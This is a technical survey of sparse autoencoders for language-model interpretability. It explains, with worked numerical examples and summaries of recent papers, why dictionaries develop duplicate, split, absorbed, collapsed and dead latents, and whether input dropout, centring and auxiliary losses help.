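# Duplicate and collapsed features in sparse autoencoders, and dropout on the inputs as a remedy

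## Sparse autoencoders, duplicate features and collapse

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. It rewrites each vector of activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary. Each direction belongs to a learned unit called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent captures one feature, meaning one property that the larger network represents, such as French text or a citation in a scientific paper. In trained dictionaries, however, some latents are near-copies of others and some never fire, so the dictionary misses features that it had room for.

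### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Pythia-70m, a small open model common in SAE research, each vector has 512 numbers. These numbers are hard to interpret one at a time. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

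The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine similarity of about 0.31, so a readout along one also picks up nearly a third of its neighbour's activity. This interference is tolerable if neighbouring features are rarely active together. An n-dimensional space can hold only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

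Those were toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over to real ones. SAEs assume that much of it does. If so, an activation x is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, and the task is to find the directions and the weights. With more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations give the same x. Sparsity narrows the choice. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that a whole dataset may span a great many concepts, while a single sentence or image contains very few. A combination with few nonzero weights is therefore a reasonable guess at which features the model represented in x.

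### Encoding and reconstruction

In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder computes how strongly each latent fires on x, and the decoder adds up the directions:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Row i of the encoder matrix is the pattern to which latent i responds, column i of the decoder matrix is the direction that latent i adds, and the b terms are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of them to make this loss small:

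$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant λ. It replaces L0, the average number of latents active on one input, because the gradient of a count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimize it. The L1 penalty also shrinks every activation toward zero, including the correct ones, and a researcher who wants a particular L0 has to find the right λ by trial and error.

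TopK removes the sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest latent activations on each input and zeroes the rest, so k sets L0 directly and the loss is just reconstruction error. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs instead. Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed better than the ReLU design at equal sparsity, and that the gap grew with scale.

Large dictionaries also lose latents along the way. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in Gao and colleagues' tests went dead, which they defined as not firing for 10 million tokens. Their main repair is an auxiliary loss. It takes the part of x that the reconstruction missed, e = x − x̂, and trains a set number of the dead latents to reconstruct that remainder as ê:

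$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical setting, with α = 1/32 and 512 inactive latents. Together with an encoder initialized as the transpose of the decoder, the auxiliary loss left only 7% of latents dead in a 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4. The auxiliary loss trains inactive latents to fire, but neither it nor the L1 penalty compares the directions of different latents.

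A toy case with made-up numbers shows the arithmetic. Let activations have three dimensions and the SAE four latents, with directions d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0, 0, 1) and d₄ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Set the offsets to zero, give the encoder the same directions as the decoder, and take k = 2. For x = (2.0, 0.7, 0.8), the encoder's dot products are 2.0, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.06. TopK keeps latents 1 and 4, and the decoder returns

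2.0 · d₁ + 1.06 · d₄ = (2.0, 0.636, 0.848),

with a squared error of 0.0064. Without the cut, all four latents would fire and the sum would overshoot to about (2.0, 1.34, 1.65), because d₄ overlaps with d₂ and d₃. Under the L1 loss the same choice turns into a price. Latents 1, 2 and 3 can reproduce x exactly for a penalty of 3.5λ, while latents 1 and 4 cost 0.0064 + 3.06λ. The two-latent code is cheaper once λ passes about 0.015.

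Training an SAE doesn't label its latents, so people interpret them afterwards, and with thousands or millions of latents they use a language model for most of the work. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) already ran the full pipeline, from sampling activations to training an SAE to scoring its latents automatically. In the basic version that Peng and colleagues describe, a language model compares texts on which a latent fires strongly with texts on which it fires weakly, and describes what the strong ones share. A language model then marks which other texts contain that concept. The autointerpretability score measures how well those marks agree with the latent's actual firing.

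A high score is weaker evidence than it looks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews control experiments in which SAEs with some of their weights frozen at random starting values, or held close to them, scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

### Five faults

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate latents | Two or more latents do nearly the same job | Two latents both fire on words ending in "-ing" |
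| Feature splitting | Several narrower latents divide one feature among them | One latent fires on tokens that start with "l", another on tokens that start with "L" |
| Feature absorption | A specific latent takes over part of a general feature, and the general latent fails to fire there | The "starts with S" latent is silent on "short" |
| Feature collapse | Many latents converge on one direction, or a small recurring subset handles most inputs | A tenth of the latents carry most of the activation |
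| Dead latents | A latent never, or almost never, fires | A latent is silent for 10 million tokens |

Splitting is the fault that looks most like duplication. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) in a dictionary of 512, and three in a dictionary of 4,096. One of the three preferred letters and another preferred digits. A hurried reader would have taken the third for a duplicate because it seemed to follow no rule, but the researchers noticed that its strings decoded to ordinary ASCII text.

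Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) use a more mechanical check in *A is for Absorption*. They train a simple classifier for a concept on one latent, then on two, and see whether accuracy jumps. It did for "starts with L", because the upper-case and lower-case latents each carry information that the other lacks. A copy that fired on the same tokens would have added almost nothing. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) doesn't separate splits from copies in this way, and discusses a punctuation feature that fragments into commas, periods and question marks together with redundancy. But a comma latent and a question-mark latent carry different information, even if the general punctuation latent is missing.

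Unlike duplication, which gives a feature surplus latents, absorption leaves gaps in where a feature's latent fires. The "short" example comes from an SAE that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 model. One latent there is good at detecting tokens that start with S, but doesn't fire on "short". Chanin and colleagues traced the missing information to a latent for the word "short" itself. That latent's direction aligns with the S direction only about a fifth as much as the main latent's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount along the S direction. Once they had removed the S component from it, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling. Sparsity pressure favors absorption because it lets one latent fire instead of two.

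Two latents can do "nearly the same job" in several senses. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) distinguish three: the latents' decoder directions agree, their firing patterns agree, or their effects on the model's output agree. They prove that direction and firing can disagree completely, even in an SAE that reconstructs perfectly, because latents with the same direction may never fire together and latents that always fire together may have orthogonal directions. Anyone who claims that a dictionary is full of duplicates therefore needs to specify which kind. The "-ing" pair matches in yet another sense, because its latents have the same written explanation, though two rather different latents can share a vague description.

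The word "collapse" is even more confusing, because papers use it for nearly opposite things. Bricken and colleagues call a latent "collapsed" when several features have merged into one broad one, which happens when a dictionary is too small. Lim and colleagues use "dictionary collapse" in connection with latents that stop firing. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) also uses "collapse" only for units that never activate, and treats redundancy as a separate problem. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies "dead features" to a small set of latents that fire on every example, though most people would use "dead" for latents that never fire.

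*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of collapse as defined in the table. In a TopK SAE with about 128 latents active per input, the top 10% of latents held roughly 86% of the activation mass. The paper also reports a maximum coherence (the highest similarity between any two directions) of about 0.99 for TopK, which it interprets as high redundancy. A maximum this high means that at least one pair of near-copies exists, but it doesn't measure how many there are.

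### What duplicates cost

The most obvious harm from a duplicate is that it takes a place among the active latents. In the toy SAE, suppose latent 2 is replaced with a copy of latent 1. Both copies now score 2.0 on the same x, so both make the top two and latent 4 drops out. Even the best weights for that pair, such as 1.0 each, return only (2.0, 0, 0), and the squared error rises from 0.0064 to 1.13. Training therefore strongly discourages copies that fire together. Copies that fire on separate shares of the inputs do much less harm, because they reconstruct as well as a single latent would and waste only width. But width is the reason for training a large dictionary. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, and for that purpose a missing feature probably hurts more than a slightly worse reconstruction.

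Copies also complicate attribution, which means crediting a model's output to particular latents. Suppose a feature raises the score of the right answer by 6 points, and two copies each contribute half of that effect. Switching off either copy lowers the score by about 3 points, so a researcher who ranks latents by effect may overlook both. If each copy instead activates on a different half of the cases, it has its full effect there, but a monitor that tracks only one copy misses the other half.

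Third, duplicate features can mislead anyone who compares SAEs by their average autointerpretability score. Pan, Wang and Lei (2025), in *Beyond Sparsity*, give an example in which two latents share the explanation "words ending in -ing", with scores of 0.56 and 0.57. A third latent, for measurements in metres, scores 0.38, and the feature needed for the question "What color is the cat?" is missing. The average over the three latents is 0.50. Removing the weaker duplicate lowers the average to 0.475, though no information is lost. Replacing it with a new feature that scores 0.40 lowers the average to 0.45, though the dictionary then covers more. Ranking by average score therefore favours the dictionary with the duplicate. *Beyond Sparsity* argues more generally that the usual measures (reconstruction against sparsity, downstream performance and the quality of single explanations) don't capture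 how varied a dictionary is.

Studies disagree on how common duplicates are. In work on Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, Pan and colleagues report that only 85% of features in standard TopK SAEs are unique. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-70m as Pan and colleagues, and report that near-duplicates were rare at every k they tried. The studies may well differ because they trained their SAEs differently and used different definitions of a duplicate.

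Pan and colleagues propose an easy remedy to try, which is to apply dropout to the SAE's input, setting randomly chosen coordinates of the activation vector to zero, and train the SAE to reconstruct the original vector. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) also uses masking during training, mainly to address absorption and brittle latents. The practical question is whether corrupting the training inputs this way produces a dictionary with fewer duplicates and more distinct features.

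## Why the training objective tolerates duplicates

The ordinary training loss doesn't remove duplicate latents, which leaves a problem for dropout to fix. An exact copy can add nothing to the loss, and a near-copy sometimes lowers the loss by more than a latent for a new feature would.

### The price of an exact copy

Suppose two latents share a decoder direction d of length 1, and an input contains that direction with strength z. If the latents fire at a and b, the decoder adds (a + b)d. The reconstruction is correct whenever a + b = z, and the L1 cost is then

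$$\lambda(a + b) = \lambda z$$

however the latents divide z between them. One latent at 3.0 costs 3λ, and so do two latents at 1.5, or one at 2.9 and the other at 0.1. A ReLU encoder can produce such splits exactly. Multiply a latent's encoder row and offset by 0.7 to make one copy and by 0.3 to make the other. Because ReLU(0.7u) = 0.7 · ReLU(u), the copies' activations add up to the original activation on every input, so the SAE with the extra copy has the same loss as the SAE without it.

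If a feature of strength 1 is split evenly between two copies, the L1 penalty stays at 1, so it neither rewards nor discourages copying. A penalty on squared activations would fall from 1 to 0.5, which would reward copying. A penalty on square roots would rise to 1.41, and a count of active latents would rise to 2, so both would discourage it.

TopK limits how many latents can be active on each input, so two copies that fire together waste one of the k places, as in the toy SAE. Two copies that fire on different inputs use only one place at a time, the same as a single latent. This requires the encoder to separate the two groups of inputs, for example by making one copy respond to the feature in program code and the other in ordinary prose, but the decoder directions can stay identical. BatchTopK works the same way, except that the places are shared across a whole batch.

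Shi and colleagues describe something similar in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on a task where it must work out who receives something in a sentence. At least ten latents share a single two-valued property of position. Each fires on a small set of prompts with no obvious meaning, and the sets mostly don't overlap. A causal test would be needed to tell whether these latents are copies or have distinct roles, but they do split one property across different inputs, which TopK permits.

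### Does L1 suppress the spare copy?

*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, which appeared in January 2026, argues that it does. On this account, using both copies improves nothing, so the L1 penalty "suppresses the redundant copy". That would follow if the first latent went on firing at full strength while the second one added to the bill. But then the two together would overshoot the target, and training would correct both of them. For a single input, the loss is (z − a − b)² + λ(a + b), and its gradient is

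$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = 2(a + b - z) + \lambda$$

Both copies' activations receive the same gradient, so gradient descent changes their sum but not their difference. With a feature value of z = 1 and a sparsity coefficient of λ = 0.1, copies that start at 1.0 and 0.4 settle at 0.775 and 0.175. Real training is less regular because it adjusts weights shared by all inputs, but neither term of the loss specifically penalizes the duplicate.

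The paper's experiments support decorrelation penalties, but they don't test the statement about L1, which rests on the argument alone. They use 64 units and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The paper measures redundancy as the squared distance between the units' correlation matrix and the identity matrix. In its own decoder-free model, an explicit decorrelation penalty cut this from 1,875 to 29. For the baseline, an ordinary L1-trained SAE, it reports accuracy, sparsity, size and reconstruction error, but not redundancy.

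Crosscoders provide direct evidence that the training objective tolerates duplicates. A crosscoder is an SAE variant that trains one dictionary on the activations of two models at once. Each latent has a single activation but two decoder directions, one per model, and its L1 penalty is the activation times the summed lengths of the two directions. If both models represent a concept, one shared latent with unit-length directions can cover it at a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 per unit of activation. Two latents, each with a unit-length direction in only one of the models, incur the same penalty, (1 + 0) + (0 + 1) = 2. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training and found such pairs, with a cosine similarity of 1. These pairs are misleading because one latent in each looks like a concept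 that only the chat model has.

A BatchTopK crosscoder with the same L0 of 100 largely avoided the problem. Minder and colleagues had expected this because BatchTopK limits how many latents can be active, which makes duplicates inefficient. This reasoning fits crosscoder twins well, since both models process the same text and the twins fire together, but it doesn't cover copies that fire on different inputs.

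The L1 penalty does depend on the latents' directions, though. Two latents that point 37 degrees either side of a component need a total activation of about 1.25 to reproduce one unit of it, while a latent that points straight along it needs 1.0. L1 therefore penalizes the pair more, but TopK doesn't penalize the extra activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested the effect of adding an L1 term to TopK SAEs and found that the most important latents became more alike across training runs with different random seeds. An L1 term can therefore help determine which direction the latents learn, but it doesn't limit how many latents learn it.

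### When a near-copy beats a new feature

A copy can be useful, not just harmless, if the feature's direction varies a little from input to input. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measured.

A common feature of strength 1 might point 15 degrees to one side of its mean direction on half of its inputs and 15 degrees to the other side on the rest. A single latent along the mean direction misses the sideways part, which is sin²15° = 6.7% of the feature's energy (its squared length). Two latents, one for each side, reconstruct the feature fully. Their cosine similarity is cos 30° = 0.87, and only one fires at a time, so under TopK the pair uses no more active slots than a single latent would.

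If the feature is present in 10% of inputs, the second latent, a near-copy of the first, lowers the average squared error by 0.10 × 0.067 = 0.0067. A latent for a new feature of the same strength removes all of that feature's energy on the inputs where it occurs, so it lowers the error by more only if the new feature occurs in more than 0.67% of inputs. Training on reconstruction error alone therefore favours the near-copy over a latent for any rarer feature.

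An L1 penalty barely changes the threshold. At λ = 0.1 it rises to about 0.70%, because shrinkage makes the new latent a little less valuable too. The distribution of the feature's direction matters more. If the direction is spread evenly over the 30 degrees rather than concentrated at the two ends, one latent misses only 2.3% of the energy and two latents that fire one at a time miss 0.6%. The threshold then falls to about 0.17%, but many rare features are still below it.

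Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a related result for L1. Adding any new direction inside a feature's subspace lowers the loss if inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in that subspace, every activation is optimal, and the penalty is small enough. To see why, suppose a feature fills a plane and two perpendicular latents span it. Those two can already reconstruct every point, but an input of strength 1 halfway between them requires an activation of 0.71 from each, for an L1 penalty of 1.41λ. A third latent on the diagonal would reconstruct the same input with a penalty of λ.

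They also consider a dictionary whose spare latents exactly copy its basis directions. Some arbitrarily small rotations of a copy within the subspace lower the loss, so L1 turns exact copies into near-copies in this setting. A copy of a one-dimensional feature has no useful direction in which to rotate, and the proof doesn't extend to TopK.

### Tiling a feature manifold

Some features vary in this way. In the language model Mistral-7B, the activations for the names of the months form a ring, and Dalili and Mahdavi could change which month the model predicted by moving an activation around the ring. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold. A standard SAE can only cover it with straight directions. Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 latents that respond to month names in one SAE trained on Mistral-7B.

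Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn the choice between a near-copy and a new feature into a general allocation problem. Feature i occurs in a fraction pᵢ of inputs, and the loss on it is Lᵢ(nᵢ) if the SAE devotes nᵢ latents to it. With N latents in all, training has to solve

$$\min \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

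The next latent goes wherever pᵢ times the fall in Lᵢ is largest, which is the comparison in the 15-degree example.

The loss separates into a sum like this only if each latent fires for just one feature, its decoder direction lies inside that feature's subspace, and the subspaces of different features are perpendicular. Michaud and colleagues make these assumptions for convenience and point out that real features violate them. They also assume that training finds the best allocation, which gradient descent may not do.

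If every feature is a fixed direction that is either present or absent, the first latent captures all of it and a second adds nothing. The best SAE then gives one latent to each of the N most common features, and doubling the width doubles the number of features found. Manifolds change this because Lᵢ can keep falling. Let the loss on a manifold fall as n^(−β), and let the frequency of the i-th most common feature fall as i^(−(1+α)). The gain from one more latent on the manifold then shrinks as n^(−(1+β)), while the gain from the next new feature shrinks as i^(−(1+α)). If β is larger than α, the manifold stops being worth it early on, and the number of features found still grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, the manifold takes a growing share of the dictionary, and the number of features found grows only as

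$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would capture only five times as many features. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common feature a manifold and left the others as fixed directions. With β far below α, 100 million latents captured 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents tiled that manifold.

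Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on the shape of the manifolds. When Michaud and colleagues trained L1 SAEs on points from a circle, the loss levelled off only after dozens of latents. On higher-dimensional spheres, adding latents kept lowering the loss up to at least 10,000, with β around 0.05 in six to eight dimensions. These points all had the same length. When lengths varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each sign, and the latents no longer tiled the manifold. Michaud and colleagues consider varying lengths more realistic and call this result probably the strongest argument against the worry.

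The likely reason is that the width of the arc on which a ReLU latent fires depends on the input's length. With no offset, the latent fires on half the circle, so it needs a negative offset to fire on less. If the offset requires the dot product to exceed 0.9, the latent fires within 26 degrees of its direction for inputs of length 1, within 63 degrees for inputs of length 2, and never for inputs of length 0.5. A fine tiling therefore fails when lengths vary. TopK SAEs may still allow one. Without offsets, doubling an input's length doubles every latent's score and leaves their ranking unchanged, so each latent keeps its arc at any length. The published curves cover ReLU SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs (a variant in which each latent learns its own firing threshold), so the reassuring result may not hold for TopK.

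Dalili and Mahdavi give some evidence that a small k in TopK can split a feature across many latents, at least if the feature has many dimensions. They prove that if fewer latents can fire together than the feature has dimensions, the number of directions needed grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks. For a six-dimensional feature with one active latent, halving the error multiplies their lower bound by 32. If as many latents can fire together as there are dimensions, a basis is enough. In synthetic data, they counted the latents that made up 90% of the squared contributions to a feature. Cutting L0 from 64 to 32 raised this count from about 32 to about 647 for 16-dimensional features, and reconstruction also got worse. For four-dimensional features, the count stayed near 8.

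The value of α is also hard to estimate. Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two Gemma 2 SAEs by how often they fire, measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and took these to suggest an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But this estimate isn't very reliable, because the slope in their own model is −(1 + α), so slopes this shallow would make α negative.

The evidence that trained SAEs tile manifolds is mixed. Latents that tile a manifold finely should have very close neighbours, but Michaud and colleagues found few in the Gemma 2 SAEs. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97 cosine similarity, but in the one they investigated, every such neighbour was dead across more than 250 million tokens and so wasn't tiling anything. In an L1 SAE on Inception-v1, an image-recognition network, a meaningful fraction of the 7,680 latents did have a very close neighbour.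 These could be tiling a manifold or simply be duplicates, which L1 hardly discourages.

### How hierarchy leads to splitting and absorption

Tiling needs a feature whose direction varies, but splitting and absorption can arise even when directions are fixed, as long as some features imply others. For example, the token "short" starts with S, so the "short" feature never occurs without the "starts with S" feature.

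Chanin and colleagues work through the arithmetic. Let the two features have perpendicular directions f₁ ("starts with S") and f₂ ("short"), each with strength 1. An activation is then f₁ for most S-words and f₁ + f₂ for "short". The readable solution has one latent per feature, and both fire on "short". Now move a share δ of the S direction into the second latent, so that its decoder direction becomes f₂ + δf₁. The first latent no longer needs to supply that share on "short", so subtract δf₂ from its encoder row. On "short" it now fires at 1 − δ, and the decoder returns

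$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The reconstruction is still perfect, and nothing changes on other S-words because f₂ is absent. But the L1 penalty on "short" falls from 2 to 2 − δ, so the loss keeps falling until δ = 1, when the S latent no longer activates on "short".

As Shi and colleagues point out, the proof covers a single family of solutions, with no offsets and with decoder directions of any length. It doesn't show that the best possible SAE absorbs. The free length looks like the more serious gap, since f₂ + f₁ has length 1.41 and L1 SAEs usually hold directions at length 1. But the correction is simple. At length 1, the "short" latent has to fire at √(1 + δ²) instead of 1, and absorption still pays:

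| Share absorbed (δ) | "Starts with S" latent on "short" | "Short" latent, direction of length 1 | L1 cost | L1 cost in the original proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

Training produces these solutions in practice. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rare features occurred only together with the common one, the rare feature's latent absorbed the common feature's direction, and the common feature's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both. The other two features were unaffected.

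Absorption was weaker but still occurred when the data was less tidy. When the common feature varied in strength, its latent still fired on inputs with both features, but only as a small correction, at about 0.22 instead of 1. When the rare feature occurred alone 5% of the time, the common latent fired at 0.67. A BatchTopK SAE with no L1 term also showed absorption, because using one latent to cover both features lets another latent fire.

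Splitting also reduces the number of active latents. A small dictionary might have one general latent for both lower-case "l" and upper-case "L". A larger one can have a latent for each, combining the shared "L" direction with the case, so that a single active latent reconstructs both facts about a token. The general latent is then unnecessary, because every such token is either upper or lower case. Absorption happens when only some of the special cases get their own latents. For example, "short" has its own latent, but many other S-words still depend on the general one, which remains in the dictionary but doesn't activate on "short".

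A larger dictionary has room for more special cases, so on this account absorption should get worse with width. Chanin and colleagues found this in the Gemma 2 SAEs, where absorption rose with both width and sparsity. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to protect the general latents from absorption by requiring the first latents to reconstruct the input by themselves.

Absorption also makes directions more alike, though not necessarily by much. In the worked example, it raises the cosine similarity between the two decoder directions from 0 to 0.71. But the real "short" latent has a similarity of only 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction that a trained classifier found, so searching the dictionary for similar directions would miss that pair.

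Even independent features can merge. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one latent for each colour and each shape has six latents and uses two of them to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with one latent for each of the nine combinations uses only one. The larger dictionary has sparser activations but contains no new information, and any two of its latents that share a colour or a shape have a cosine similarity of 0.5 (if the original directions are perpendicular and equally strong). Width can even make up for a lack of learning, as on a toy distribution cited by Shi and colleagues, where a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two. An oversized dictionary can also lower its training loss by fitting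 noise.

### What a larger dictionary adds

If the loss rewards both new features and finer versions of old ones, a larger SAE should contain both. Leask and colleagues tested this with a method they call stitching, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. A latent that carries new information should reduce the error. If the smaller SAE already has the latent's information, adding it again makes the reconstruction overshoot.

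They trained eight L1 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They called a latent from a larger SAE novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller one was at most 0.7, and otherwise a reconstruction latent. An earlier write-up by two of the researchers, Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the counts for the step from 768 latents to 1,536:

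| Latents in the larger SAE | Number | Lower the error when inserted | Raise the error when inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 | 598 |

By this test, 657 latents, about 43% of the larger dictionary, were new. One fires on "make sure", and its closest match in the small SAE, a latent for words like "suggest" and "note", has a similarity of 0.35. Inserting all the novel latents into the small SAE cut its error by almost 10%. Chance differences between training runs probably explain little of the novelty, because when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7.

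The threshold identifies novel latents well but reconstruction latents poorly, since almost a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error. The threshold also doesn't transfer between models. For two Gemma 2 SAEs, the crossover from helpful to harmful latents was at about 0.4.

Reconstruction latents mostly increase sparsity. When Leask and colleagues replaced latents in the smaller SAE with groups of similar reconstruction latents, L0 almost always fell, while the error usually rose a little. Some reconstruction latents simply split a small-SAE latent into more specific ones. Bussmann and Leask found one weekday latent in the 768-latent SAE and separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and other days in the 49,152-latent SAE. The weekday direction lay close to the mean of the directions for individual days. Other reconstruction latents, like the one for the blue square, each resemble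 several small-SAE latents.

To test for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the 49,152-latent one. Its 2,304 latents, about four of them active per direction, explained 55% of the variance. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given a breakdown like this, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

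Adding width also reduces the error less as SAEs grow. From 768 latents to 98,304, a 128-fold increase, the error fell by 58%, and the last doubling contributed only 6%. Bussmann and Leask tried to avoid adding finer versions of existing latents by collecting only novel latents from SAEs of increasing size and then retraining the decoder. Their combined SAE had a lower error with 40,214 latents than the ordinary one with 98,304. But combined SAEs of this kind activate far more latents per input (about 110 instead of 44 at a width near 10,000), which lowers the error by itself, so we can't tell from this comparison how much width the ordinary SAE wasted.

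These counts also don't measure how many duplicates a single dictionary contains. The 879 reconstruction latents outnumber the 768 latents they resemble, so some of them must share a nearest match. But those latents aren't necessarily duplicates, because two directions can each have a similarity of 0.7 to a third and still be almost perpendicular to each other.

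## How latents collapse or fall out of use during training

Training may never learn a new latent even if it would lower the loss. Some latents receive no gradient from the start, and others end up activating on only a few extreme inputs.

### How a latent dies

A latent learns only from inputs on which it fires. When its activation is zero, it adds nothing to the reconstruction, so a small change to its encoder row or decoder direction leaves the loss unchanged, and gradient descent updates neither of them. A latent that doesn't fire on any input therefore stays as it is.

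Many latents start out this way, as Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) show in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. They split a latent's score (its value before ReLU) into a constant part and a part that varies with the input:

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Here wᵢ is the encoder row and μ is the mean activation. If one coordinate is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1, a latent with a weight of 0.01 on that coordinate starts from a score of +10 and fires on every input, while one with a weight of −0.01 starts from −10 and never fires. TopK silences more latents, because even a latent with positive scores gets no gradient if k others always score higher.

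Their diagnostic, γ, is the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Over 100,000 inputs, the expected share of latents that start with no positive score is

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives almost none at γ = 1, 30% at γ = 8, and close to half when γ is very large. For TopK with n latents, the share that never reach the top k is about Φ(t − 4.26/γ), with t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n). With 8,192 latents and k = 64, that is 97% at γ = 8. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the observed rate of the first kind of death and 0.89 with the second.

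The remedy is to start the SAE's input offset at the mean activation, or at a similar centre that outliers affect less. Training can learn this offset, but slowly. In synthetic data with γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. On ESM3, a protein model, centring cut the share of latents dead at the start from 83% to near zero. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents then captured 100 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents captured 73.

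Centring matters less for most language models. GPT-2 and Pythia have a low γ, and Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on the residual stream (the running sum of all layers' outputs) of every language model they tried. Dead latents are harder to avoid on attention outputs, which occupy fewer dimensions, so a random direction lies partly outside the space they use. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found that the effective dimensionality of attention outputs was about 60% of the full space, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. They initialized the latents inside the subspace with the most variance and switched to SparseAdam, an optimizer for gradients that are mostly zero. Together, these changes cut dead latents from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million latents on Llama 3.1 8B.

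### Reviving dead latents

Latents are counted as dead if they do not activate over a long window, so the count depends on the window chosen. If the window is short, latents for rare features also count as dead. Wang and colleagues use 10 million tokens, while Dalili and Mahdavi use 100 training steps for GPT-2 and 1,000 for Mistral.

The usual remedy for dead latents is an auxiliary loss that trains them on whatever the reconstruction missed. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies it to an SAE with 9,216 latents trained on Gemini text embeddings. At k = 64, the average number of dead latents fell from 2,713 to 38, though the three runs varied widely. Doubling k without the auxiliary loss left 1,296 dead.

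The auxiliary loss normally passes scores through ReLU, so a latent whose scores are all negative gets no gradient from it either. Simon and colleagues found that the loss mainly helps by preventing further deaths. Without it, some weaker latents would drop below zero as the strongest ones shrink during training. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces the ReLU in the auxiliary loss with a version that lets a small gradient through for negative scores, though the check it reports is synthetic. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of tests on artificial data, many latents counted as dead at an L0 of 15 despite the auxiliary loss. They still fired occasionally, which suggests training had settled into a poor solution.

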